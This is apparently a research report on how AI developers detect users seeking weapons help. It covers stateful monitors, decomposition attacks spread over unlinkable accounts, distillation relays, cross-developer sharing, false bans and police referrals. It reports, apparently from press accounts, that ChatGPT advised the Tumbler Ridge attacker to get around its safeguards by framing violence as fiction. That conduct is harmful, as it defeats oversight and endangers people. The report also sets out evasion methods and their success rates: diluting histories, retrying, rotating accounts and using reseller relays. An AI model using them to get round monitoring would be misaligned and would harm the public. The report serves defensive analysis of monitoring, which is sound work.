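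Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The monitor that caught 96% of harmful conversations met this standard in only 17% of them. The best design, in which one model picks out relevant passages and another judges them, met it in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps, and that only one conversation contained nothing harmful up to the alarm.

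An early alarm is a nuisance if it automatically halts an agent doing legitimate work. It may be useful for account-level enforcement, because a reviewer trying to stop a weapons project would want to know about the preparations. But the reviewer would have less evidence at that stage, so an early alarm is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

Whether a flag counts as a mistake also depends on whether a developer is judging the agent or the account. Some monitors in the benchmark judge the agent's actions rather than the conversation's topic. With most of the underlying models, these monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the agent did no harm. A team reviewing the account might count many of them as successes because the user still asked for the harmful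 step.

### Users who hide the pattern

A user can bury a few revealing requests among many ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues found that this defeats a monitor that reads only the most recent requests, because it no longer sees the revealing ones. Their buffer holds up better because it keeps suspicious requests regardless of age, but enough ordinary traffic still increased false positives for every monitor they tried. Many people would dilute their history unintentionally by using the same account for work, recipes and homework.

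Spreading requests over time has a similar effect if the developer deletes old records. Sun and colleagues tested this by spacing the pieces of each project as far apart as they could. Their system stayed nearly as accurate when it could store only a quarter of the traffic, because it merged similar old requests instead of discarding the oldest. A developer might therefore keep a compact record for longer than the conversations, which could help detect a project that outlasts a 30-day retention period. Customers might object to the longer record too.

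Repeated attempts can also help an attacker get past a monitor. Shen and colleagues let an automated attacker abandon a blocked line of questioning and try another. It reached its goal against TurnGate 26% of the time with one round of attempts and nearly 68% of the time with five. In the test by Sun and colleagues, a similar attacker succeeded about 99% of the time with no defence and 9% of the time against their system. An attacker who knew exactly how the system worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, and extra attempts hardly helped.

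Sun and colleagues explain that failed attempts stay in the system's record and make later ones easier to recognise. This is a good argument for acting against accounts as well as blocking answers. A user can retry without limit if a filter keeps no record of blocked attempts, but a developer that counts them can treat the tenth as evidence about the user.

### What is detectable when the history is complete

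The difference between harmful and harmless users' histories limits how well any monitor can tell the two groups apart. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance, *D*, which is 0 if both groups produce the same histories equally often and 1 if their histories never coincide. *D* is the largest gap that any set of histories could produce between the chance that a harmful user's history is in the set and the chance that a harmless user's is. The histories a monitor flags are one such set, so the share of harmful users it catches can exceed the share of harmless users it flags by at most *D*. If *D* is 0.6, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless users can catch at most 61% of harmful ones.

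The basic argument for stateful monitoring is that reading earlier requests can increase *D* but never reduce it. Each of the five questions from the man planning to attack a public event is common, but few innocent people would ask all five. For a virologist in a weapons programme, however, *D* may be close to zero even with a complete history, because a vaccine researcher could send the same requests in the same order. A better monitor still couldn't tell these two people apart without information from outside the conversation.

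No published test shows how large *D* is for real weapons work. Brown and colleagues used real biology questions, but only 50. Glukhov and colleagues measured leaks with proxy questions on biology and chemistry, and did not test a monitor that reads a user's history. Shen and colleagues covered chemistry, and the other studies used stand-ins such as company fraud or general harmful prompts. None of these studies followed a project for weeks or tested help with rockets or drones.

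A monitor trained on one subject may work less well on another, so results from stand-ins may not carry over. When Shen and colleagues trained and tested TurnGate on chemistry, it missed 12% of harmful conversations and blocked 3% of harmless ones. When they trained it on cybersecurity instead, it missed 41% of the harmful chemistry conversations and blocked 26% of the harmless ones. A developer that wants to detect work on pathogens may therefore need realistic examples of such work, which are scarce and dangerous to create.

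A complete history also covers only what the user did with one company's models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* showed that a user can do the incriminating part on a weaker model elsewhere. A textbook or a colleague could also supply that part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks spread over several messages, recommends that tests of monitors report how much of the activity the monitor could observe and when the harmful aim first became identifiable. By that standard, the evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that a monitor with a full history has a good chance of noticing a project whose parts seldom occur together in honest work, if the user brings several of those parts to the same developer.

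## Whether a developer can link the accounts of one actor

If the man planning to attack a public event had sent his five questions from five accounts, a monitor that reviews account histories would have treated him as five people, each asking one harmless question. To assess the questions together, the developer would first have needed linkage, meaning some evidence that the accounts belonged to the same person.

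Anthropic has described such evidence most fully in cases unrelated to weapons. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers without permission to train their own models, a practice known as illicit distillation. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, technical data attached to the requests, and coordinated timing of traffic. It traced the technical data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services and confirmed the link.

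Such signals can lead a developer to treat one actor as several, so that each account looks harmless, or to treat several strangers as one actor. Suppose five students on the same university network each ask one of the man's five questions. If the developer treats a shared network address as proof of a shared identity, it will mistake the students for one person trying to build a bomb. Stolen credentials can also mix strangers' requests in one account. Anthropic found that a criminal had used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the criminal's requests arrived under the company's account.

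If a developer requires more evidence before linking accounts, it will link fewer accounts that belong to different actors, but it will also miss more accounts that belong to the same one. Which error matters more depends on how the developer uses the link. Weak evidence may justify having a reviewer look at two accounts together, but it would be a poor reason to ban them both.

### Linking requests by their content

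A developer with no useful identity data can still group requests that seem to belong to the same project, whichever accounts sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested this against an attack they built. In the attack, a weak model passed pieces of a hacking task, disguised as routine engineering, to a stronger model through separate accounts. The weak model solved none of the hard tasks alone and 37% to 40% of them with the stronger model's help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught the attack only about 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates.

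The researchers' own monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts. When enough moderately suspicious requests collect in one cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the latest. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor detected 65.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor detected 55% at the same false positive rate. Both did better with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the clustering monitor's lead was larger in some settings.

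Real services carry far more harmless traffic than that, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as such traffic grows. They also count an attack as detected if the monitor blocks any one of its requests. Blocking one request could alert a reviewer but might not stop the attack.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor under 1,159 user IDs. Changing IDs gave them limited protection because they kept reusing variants of the same attack, which fell into the same clusters. Changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters and delay a review, so the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters together. That change would do little to link the questions of the man with five questions, since one about courier rules and one about a crowded square share hardly any wording or subject matter.

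The harmless traffic in this test consisted of ordinary programming and web tasks, so the monitor could often succeed by recognising hacking. The task would be harder if legitimate users asked for the same pieces as the attacker.

### Two worlds with the same record

The retrieval system TwinGate did well on mixed traffic, and its lead author has since studied that harder problem in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A visible group contains the requests that a service can connect, for example through an account, timing or network route. An access coalition is whoever can bring a set of answers together, such as one person with ten accounts or ten friends with one each. Whether a set of answers is dangerous depends on the coalition, but the service can observe only the visible groups.

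Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C, which are harmless separately but complete a weapon together. The accounts could belong to one person or to three strangers who never meet. If the wording, order, timing and account data are identical in both cases, the developer's software receives the same input and makes the same decisions. If it releases all three answers, the attack succeeds only in the case where one person controls the accounts.

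To tell these two cases apart, the developer needs information beyond the service's record, which is the same in both. A summary, a suspicion score or a reading of the model's internal activity would also be the same, because the service computes it from that record.

This proof covers attackers who leave no useful traces, but many attackers leave some. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods. Sun and colleagues allow the developer to use any such clue, and ask what it can still do when no clues are left.

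### When returning customers help

An attacker needs every piece of the project, so a developer can stop the attack by withholding one. Withholding the piece that the fewest legitimate users want disrupts legitimate use the least. Suppose 20 legitimate users ask for that piece, and the developer can't tell their requests from the attacker's. The developer must block all 21 requests to be sure of stopping the attack, or an average of ten legitimate requests to stop it half the time.

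Let *D* be the total number of legitimate requests for the piece of each task that legitimate users request least, counted over all the tasks the developer wants to prevent. Let *B* be the number of legitimate requests the developer is willing to block. If the attacker tries each piece once, the developer can't push the attacker's chance of success below 1 − *B*/*D*. The developer can therefore get strong protection while blocking few legitimate requests when a project includes a step that hardly anyone else needs. Some steps in making a virus more dangerous may be like that, but much of the software in a guided rocket probably isn't.

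The developer can do better if legitimate users return through accounts it recognises. It can then block the first request for a critical piece from any unfamiliar account and serve the familiar ones. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues examined, this stopped every one-attempt attack and blocked only 0.8% of legitimate requests for the same pieces, or one false block per task. When legitimate users also came through unfamiliar accounts, the same protection required blocking 17.5% of those requests. Across hundreds of random arrangements between these extremes, with false blocks limited to 1%, the attacker succeeded about 80% of the time in the median case.

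An attacker's new account is easier to spot at a company that sells to the same few hundred laboratories every year than at a public chatbot that strangers join every day. The company would lose this advantage if the attacker had already used the account for ordinary work for months.

### Why retries remove most of the advantage

Suppose a developer blocks half of all attempts to obtain a piece, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries five times gets the piece with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the project needs four pieces, the chance of getting them all rises from 6% with one attempt at each to 88% with five.

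The developer could instead refuse the same piece every time, but it would then refuse every legitimate user who asks for it, even if they retry. If the developer may block only 1% of legitimate requests, the favourable arrangement that stopped every one-attempt attack lets 37% of attacks succeed within two attempts and 92% within sixteen.

These figures depend on how one counts the harm to legitimate users. They count every refusal, so a legitimate user who is refused five times adds five false blocks. Sun and colleagues also show that if each thwarted user counts once, retries don't worsen the best trade-off available. Counting each user once may be more realistic for a developer that permanently withholds a few rare pieces from the public, especially if vetted scientists can still get them through trusted access.

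An attacker can also learn from being blocked. In a simulation, an attacker who kept to one approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who used a standard learning method to favour whatever had worked before succeeded 99.4% of the time. The developer learns much less from a block, because it can't tell from the block alone whether the user was an attacker or a chemist with a legitimate question.

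This result is compatible with TwinGate's own test, even though extra attempts hardly helped the attacker there. TwinGate could recognise repeated attempts because little of the harmless traffic resembled them. When many legitimate users ask for the same thing, an attacker's tenth attempt under a tenth identity looks like a request from another customer.

### The experiment

To test these limits on working software, Sun and colleagues began with 500 invented programming tasks for cyberattacks. They kept tasks that two commercial models refused and that a local model without safety training could complete only by asking a protected service for harmless-looking pieces. They then kept only the tasks with at least ten legitimate requests for every piece. That left 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, along with 11,393 matching legitimate requests. They ran the code in each answer to check that it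 did what the attacker would need. Unrelated traffic came mainly from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The researchers compared ten policies and counted a policy as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. They set each policy's thresholds on separate tasks and did not change them afterward. The results below are for one attempt per piece.

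| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Four monitors, including TwinGate and a clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Monitor that scores word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Monitor that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Monitor that matches requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
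| Perfect recognition of pieces, with one tally for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, with a tally for each visible group | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show versions of a tenth policy, which the researchers gave an exact list of the piece each request supplies. The version with one tally for everybody counted unrelated people's requests together and blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. The version with a separate tally for each visible group divided the attacker's requests into sets that were each harmless alone, and it stopped no attacks. A policy with information on who pooled the answers would have stopped every attack with no false blocks.

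On 11 further families of tasks that neither the defences nor the attackers had trained on, and with plenty of matched requests, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one matched request for each of the attacker's, the best such policy held the success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but 84% of attacks succeeded by the fifth.

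The monitors in this test were weak. Those that relied on a language model used a very small one, which received only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests also opened with a block of standard text, so those 400 characters often ended before the question. Even after the researchers removed that text, the scores separated the attacker's requests from legitimate ones little better than chance. A stronger monitor would recognise the pieces better, but the perfect-recognition policy shows that this wouldn't be enough.

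A more basic limitation is that the researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that neither the wording nor the account could identify it. The experiment therefore measures how much unlinkable accounts weaken a developer's defences, but not how often real weapons seekers manage to be unlinkable. Its attackers also began with a plan for splitting the task that was known to work, whereas a beginner may not know which pieces to ask for. Even with no defence in place, only 262 of the 491 tasks that went through the full screening produced a working result.

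The experiment's tasks all involved software. Someone making a physical weapon must also build a working device from the answers, and may come back with questions about a particular failure. Those questions could be easier to link than the separate requests in the experiment, because they describe the same unusual object.

Sun and colleagues name several ways to avoid their result. Reliable proof of identity would make the groups a developer can see match real people more closely. A substantial cost for each new account would limit retries, though that depends on what a determined group can afford. A developer could also control how people use the answers, for instance by running generated code only inside its own systems. That could work for some biological design tools that run on a developer's servers, but not for written advice about a rocket, which the user can copy into a notebook.

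### Relays and pools of accounts

Anthropic's distillation cases show that a developer can link many accounts to one actor when that actor is large and busy. The three companies in its February 2026 report used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 per account. Many prompts were variations on one template. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, and detected one of them while it was still under way.

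Bans had less lasting effect. Companies in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude, often buy access through reseller relays, which the trade calls "transfer stations". These relays spread traffic over large pools of accounts on Anthropic's service and on outside cloud platforms, and replace any account Anthropic bans. One relay managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

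According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba reached Claude through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, disguised with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed the whole pool to one actor would have mistaken three competitors for one.

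Moonshot's relay mixed different users' requests together even more thoroughly. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude through 5,380 accounts and passed off the answers as its own model's work. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and did not know that Claude was involved. If that customer had been designing a weapon, the payment and login records would have led to Moonshot. A ban would have closed the relay's accounts but left the customer free to continue with Moonshot's own model.

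The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe the same tactics in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They say that Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and that some intermediaries strip out the data that would identify the user. They advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and subscriptions with implausibly heavy use.

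Those signs are useful for detecting distillation, which needs enormous numbers of answers. A person working on a weapon may send a few messages a day in no fixed pattern, and would look like an ordinary subscriber. Anthropic's success against distillers is therefore weak evidence that it could link the accounts of a small group of careful weapons seekers. It did connect some of the scientists in its biology cases with relays, but largely because the relays' operators had left traces of their own.

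Under zero data retention, a developer can't link accounts by their content and has to rely on payment and login records. If the customer is an intermediary, those records may identify only the intermediary.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious relay accounts to an organisation and act against everything connected with it, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Proof of identity is the kind of outside information that Sun and colleagues say a developer needs. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that people can pass identity checks with stolen documents, and that the checks may shut out legitimate users who want to remain anonymous.

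### Sharing between developers

A developer that linked every account on its own service would still miss the parts of an actor's work done on a competitor's service. The security agencies report that Chinese companies spread their work over several providers so that no single one can detect it. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare what they see. Actors also move when one developer becomes stricter. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Chinese companies turned to Google's newest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, and that Google has begun banning suspicious accounts.

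Developers mostly share indicators, such as a network address, a payment detail or a description of how an actor behaves. Anthropic sends technical indicators from its distillation cases to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. An indicator can help a second company find an account without seeing the user's conversations, but it becomes less useful when the actor changes the address or card. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer but are more likely to fit an innocent person.

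Western developers' main organised channel for sharing information is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects the agreement covers: weaknesses in models, threats, and dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological and chemical weapons. Members may share information about "potential threat actors", but the Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. That definition clearly covers a relay with fraudulent accounts, but it may not cover someone who asks about nerve agents from an account in their own name.

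In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. It gave no count of actors that one member found with another's help, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement helps members link accounts.

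The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An actor who moves to xAI or a Chinese developer is using a company outside the group, although the Forum planned to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. Members can also make their own arrangements with non-members.

Competition law may also discourage sharing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that AI companies are cautious because exchanging large amounts of user data to stop distillation could lead to prosecution. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. A short warning about one person seeking a weapon reveals much less about a company's business than a file on thousands of commercial accounts, so it should be easier to defend.

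People also disagree about who should run the exchange. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a new centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could share information about emerging threats with each other and the government. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, which he thinks would be faster than building new institutions. He also wants them to carry fewer, more useful warnings. Being selective matters for linking accounts, because a list of every address a relay has used would include many that now belong to somebody else.

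## How often legitimate users are flagged or banned

A user can lose several accounts at once over one wrong judgement if the developer links accounts and shares warnings with competitors. The number of wrong judgements depends on how good the developer's software and reviewers are, and on how rare weapons seekers are among its users.

### Why most flags are false

Nobody knows how many chatbot users want a weapon, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, 100 of whom are seeking weapons. Its detector catches 90% of the weapons seekers and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It will flag 90 weapons seekers and about 10,000 innocent users. More than 99% of its flags are false, even though it rarely misjudges any one person, because innocent users outnumber weapons seekers a million to one. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could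 wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million.

Even a false-flag rate of one in 10,000 is optimistic. The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. A detector that wrongly flagged the same share of 100 million users would flag about 1.5 million of them. A developer can reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a user, but it will then miss more people seeking weapons help.

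Human review improves these odds. Suppose reviewers read all 10,090 flagged accounts, confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. The developer would ban 81 weapons seekers and 100 innocent users, so 45% of its bans would be correct. The reviewers would also have cleared nine weapons seekers whom the software had caught. At half an hour per account, the work would occupy about three people for a year. If each account took a biologist a full day, it would occupy about 45 biologists for a year. Reviewers would also read the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people.

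The gain from review depends on reviewers having information the software lacked. If they see only the same ambiguous text, they may repeat the software's mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 10% of the flags on innocent users instead of 1%, the developer would ban 1,000 innocent users along with the 81 weapons seekers.

Anthropic used two-stage screening after a lapse in its safeguards. For eleven months until April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed in some 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which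 people deliberately attacked the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

The software had narrowed an enormous record to a set that a small team could read, and that set still contained no clear case of misuse. Anthropic could also set aside 1,135 of the flags because it knew who had written the messages and what their assignment was, which it doesn't know for most of the public.

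### What the ban and appeal figures reveal

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it reverses.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

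Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why reversals rose faster. Its detection may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. A single faulty batch of bans could also have produced many of the reversals.

The figures give only a rough idea of how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and all the other bans were deserved, the error rate was about 0.4%. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it was about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. But some innocent people never appeal, and reviewers can reject valid appeals.

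Neither percentage applies to weapons enforcement, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or evading its regional restrictions, and a single reseller relay can account for thousands of bans. If 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans concerned weapons and half were wrong, the 500 mistakes would make up 0.004% of the total, far too few to show in the published figures.

Figures for each type of harm would help, but Anthropic's main transparency page gives them only for reports of child abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives less information, listing 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals.

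European law requires somewhat more detail. OpenAI sorts its European moderation data by type of violation, method of detection and restriction applied, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. These data are a poor basis for an error rate because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot, and the company says the official template doesn't always suit such a service.

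Outside reviewers could better estimate how often legitimate users are flagged or banned if they had the evidence, but experience with social media is discouraging. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms can't or won't supply the content the centre needs to review the decision. An AI developer would have more reason to withhold content, since a weapons case may contain dangerous instructions.

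The company could instead let vetted specialists re-examine a random sample of its weapons-related bans in confidence. If they judged 20 out of 200 to be wrong, the error rate across all those bans would probably be between about 6% and 15%. The company could publish that figure without revealing anything about the cases.

### Why biology produces so many doubtful cases

To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen, so they might ask a model the same questions as someone who wanted to spread it.

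Anthropic deals with this ambiguity by building a safety margin into its filters, so they block some requests that are very likely harmless. It accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months for everyone.

A margin like that is tolerable when deciding whether to give a single answer but hard to defend when deciding whether to ban a user. Investigators therefore consider the user's affiliation, location and attempts at concealment as well as the science, as Anthropic did in its five biological cases. Each of these signals can be misleading. For example, where the state funds most laboratories, almost any scientist will have a state affiliation.

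Concealment is most useful as evidence where few innocent people have a reason for it. Suppose one in a million users is seeking a weapon, and those users are ten times as likely as others to hide their location. Learning that a user has hidden their location would then raise the chance that they are seeking a weapon to about one in 100,000. In a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, every user has to hide their location, so learning this would not raise the chance at all.

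Several signs of concealment can also have one cause. The scientist who studied bird flu reached Claude through an American server and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. An investigator might count these as separate warnings, but the scientist may have done all of this to use Claude unnoticed from an unsupported country.

Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for breaking regional rules. Such bans make it even harder to count how often legitimate users are wrongly suspected of seeking weapons help. If one of the researchers had appealed, Anthropic could have upheld the ban even if the research was entirely medical.

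### Known and alleged mistakes

No developer seems to have publicly admitted wrongly banning a scientist over suspected weapons work. This is only weak evidence that such bans are rare, because a scientist may not want to announce that an AI company suspected them of making a weapon, and the company has no duty to publish the error.

The closest evidence of a legitimate user being banned is a complaint that outsiders can't verify. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the ChatGPT user snipemanmike wrote that a question from an internet meme had led to a ban. A support agent replied that this shouldn't happen if the question was harmless, then checked the case and said the decision was final. OpenAI may have upheld a mistaken ban, or it may have seen something else in the account. Some stories of this kind are false. Anthropic has said that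 a widely shared notice, which told a Claude user they had been banned and reported to the authorities, was not real.

Particle.news' *Anthropic Reinstates Belo After 15-Hour Claude Lockout Flagged as False Positive* describes a better-documented mistake, in which Anthropic suspended Belo, a financial technology firm, after automated systems flagged it. More than 60 employees lost access to Claude, including their past conversations and the tools they had connected to it. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, said that Anthropic never named the rule the firm had supposedly broken and that Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access about 15 hours later. The report doesn't connect the suspension with weapons, but a false alarm about weapons could lock a pharmaceutical company out in the same way.

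Technical faults can also cause bans. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer-science student describes a glitch at OpenAI in June 2026. The student says many users regained access and received an email admitting that the company had "incorrectly deactivated" them, while the student's own appeals went unanswered for days.

Scientists complain more often about blocked answers than about bans. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports asking whether cells become more or less acidic while a virus multiplies inside them. OpenAI blocked the answer and suggested trusted access, but the virologist's university has no institutional account to apply through. An American doctoral student in immunology says they have already given OpenAI proof of identity, but the restrictions still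 affect half of their work. The student proposes a yearly check of individual researchers, based on their background, academic records and publications.

None of these people has proved who they are, and forums attract people with grievances, so the discussion can't show how common the problem is. But it fits the concern that trusted access leaves out scientists without the backing of a suitable institution.

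### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations when it chooses a penalty, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. The base-rate example suggests that the strength of the evidence should matter just as much. In that example, a flag from software alone has a 0.9% chance of being correct, so acting on it does more good than harm only if a correct response prevents at least 111 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. After human review, the chance rises to 45% and the required ratio falls to about 1.2.

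Of the enforcement actions, a warning does the least harm when it is mistaken. An innocent user may worry for a while or avoid the subject in future. But a weapons seeker who receives a warning learns that they are being watched and can move elsewhere before the developer finishes investigating.

How much a restriction on answers harms a legitimate user depends on the user's work. A parent whose question about food poisoning goes to a weaker model may hardly notice, while a virologist may find the weaker model's answer useless. Restrictions also affect many more people than bans do, so small harms add up. If a restriction wastes one hour for each of 10,000 innocent users, they lose 10,000 hours in total, as much as 100 people who each lose 100 hours to a mistaken ban.

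A temporary suspension stops a possible weapons project while reviewers look at the account, but it harms an innocent user more each day the review takes. If a developer automatically suspended all 10,090 flagged users in the example and could review 100 accounts a day, the last user would wait more than three months. Anthropic already warns banned users that it is answering appeals more slowly than normal. A developer that uses suspensions therefore needs enough reviewers to meet a deadline, and it could reduce the harm by letting suspended users download their past work while they wait.

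A wrongful ban is the most harmful of these mistakes, except for a report that sends police to an innocent person's home. The user may lose years of conversations, and can miss a grant deadline even if an appeal later restores the account. A reviewer who understands the science should therefore approve any ban based on suspected weapons work before it takes effect, unless the user has stated a plan to hurt people.

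Users who appeal also need to know what they are accused of. OpenAI says only that it "may" give details and reasons for its decisions. One argument for withholding some of them is that a full explanation would show weapons seekers which behaviour to hide. But a developer could tell the user that the ban concerns biological weapons without revealing what triggered it. A scientist could then send proof of their employer, their project and its safety approvals.

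## How referrals to the police have worked so far

A company can't take back a report to the police once they have acted on it, though it can restore an account it banned by mistake. AI developers disclosed very little about such reports until 2026. Most of what is now public concerns OpenAI, and much of it came out because of one account that the company banned without telling the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

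In June 2025, a 17-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account. According to O'Leary, human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and that some urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI decided that the messages did not meet its test at the time, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and closed the account without contacting the police.

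On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, shot dead two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, and set off a homemade explosive device in the school.

OpenAI did not release the conversations. In September, Mother Jones magazine described some of them, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine wrote that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. It did not describe its sources. If the exchanges are genuine and came from the account that OpenAI's staff read, the reviewers had evidence that the user was looking for ways past the safeguards, as well as a record of violent stories.

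British Columbia sued OpenAI in California the same month for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. Victims' families have also filed more than thirty suits. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police and that company leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled it. This goes further than the Journal's report that staff were divided. If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, the reviewers' notes could show which account is right.

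A report from OpenAI in June 2025 would have reached a police force that already knew about the teenager's mental-health crises and had seized guns from the household. The guns' lawful owner successfully petitioned to get them back, and a relative has said that they came back about a month before the attack. If so, the report would have been on file when somebody decided whether to return them. It could more plausibly have mattered by influencing that decision than by leading to an arrest over messages written eight months before the attack. Even this is uncertain, because the police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, while a court filing in November alleges that they returned a gun the attacker later used.

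American prosecutors have since charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. Their complaint describes messages about preparations that began in November 2025, five months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that it saw no imminent plan in June. If so, the reviewers applied the test correctly and missed the case because of the test itself.

### What changed after the attack

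In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary did not say exactly when OpenAI adopted the looser criteria under which it would have reported the account. She wrote only that outside experts had begun helping to refine them "several months ago". Global News asked the company for the date and got no answer. The revision may have come before the attack. If it did, OpenAI already had criteria that the teenager's account met but had not rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones.

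Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, tried to close that gap the following week. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standards and to pass any that met them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the conversation but did not specifically confirm the review. Solomon also said OpenAI would send a report on its systems for identifying high-risk and repeat offenders, and that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the report. Neither the results of a review nor the institute's advice appears to be public.

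OpenAI's promises to Canada included a direct contact for the police, so that reports wouldn't have to go through a general inbox. It also promised to periodically reassess how sensitive its automated detection should be. Changing that sensitivity would affect more people than changing the referral criteria, because reviewers can only report accounts that the software has flagged.

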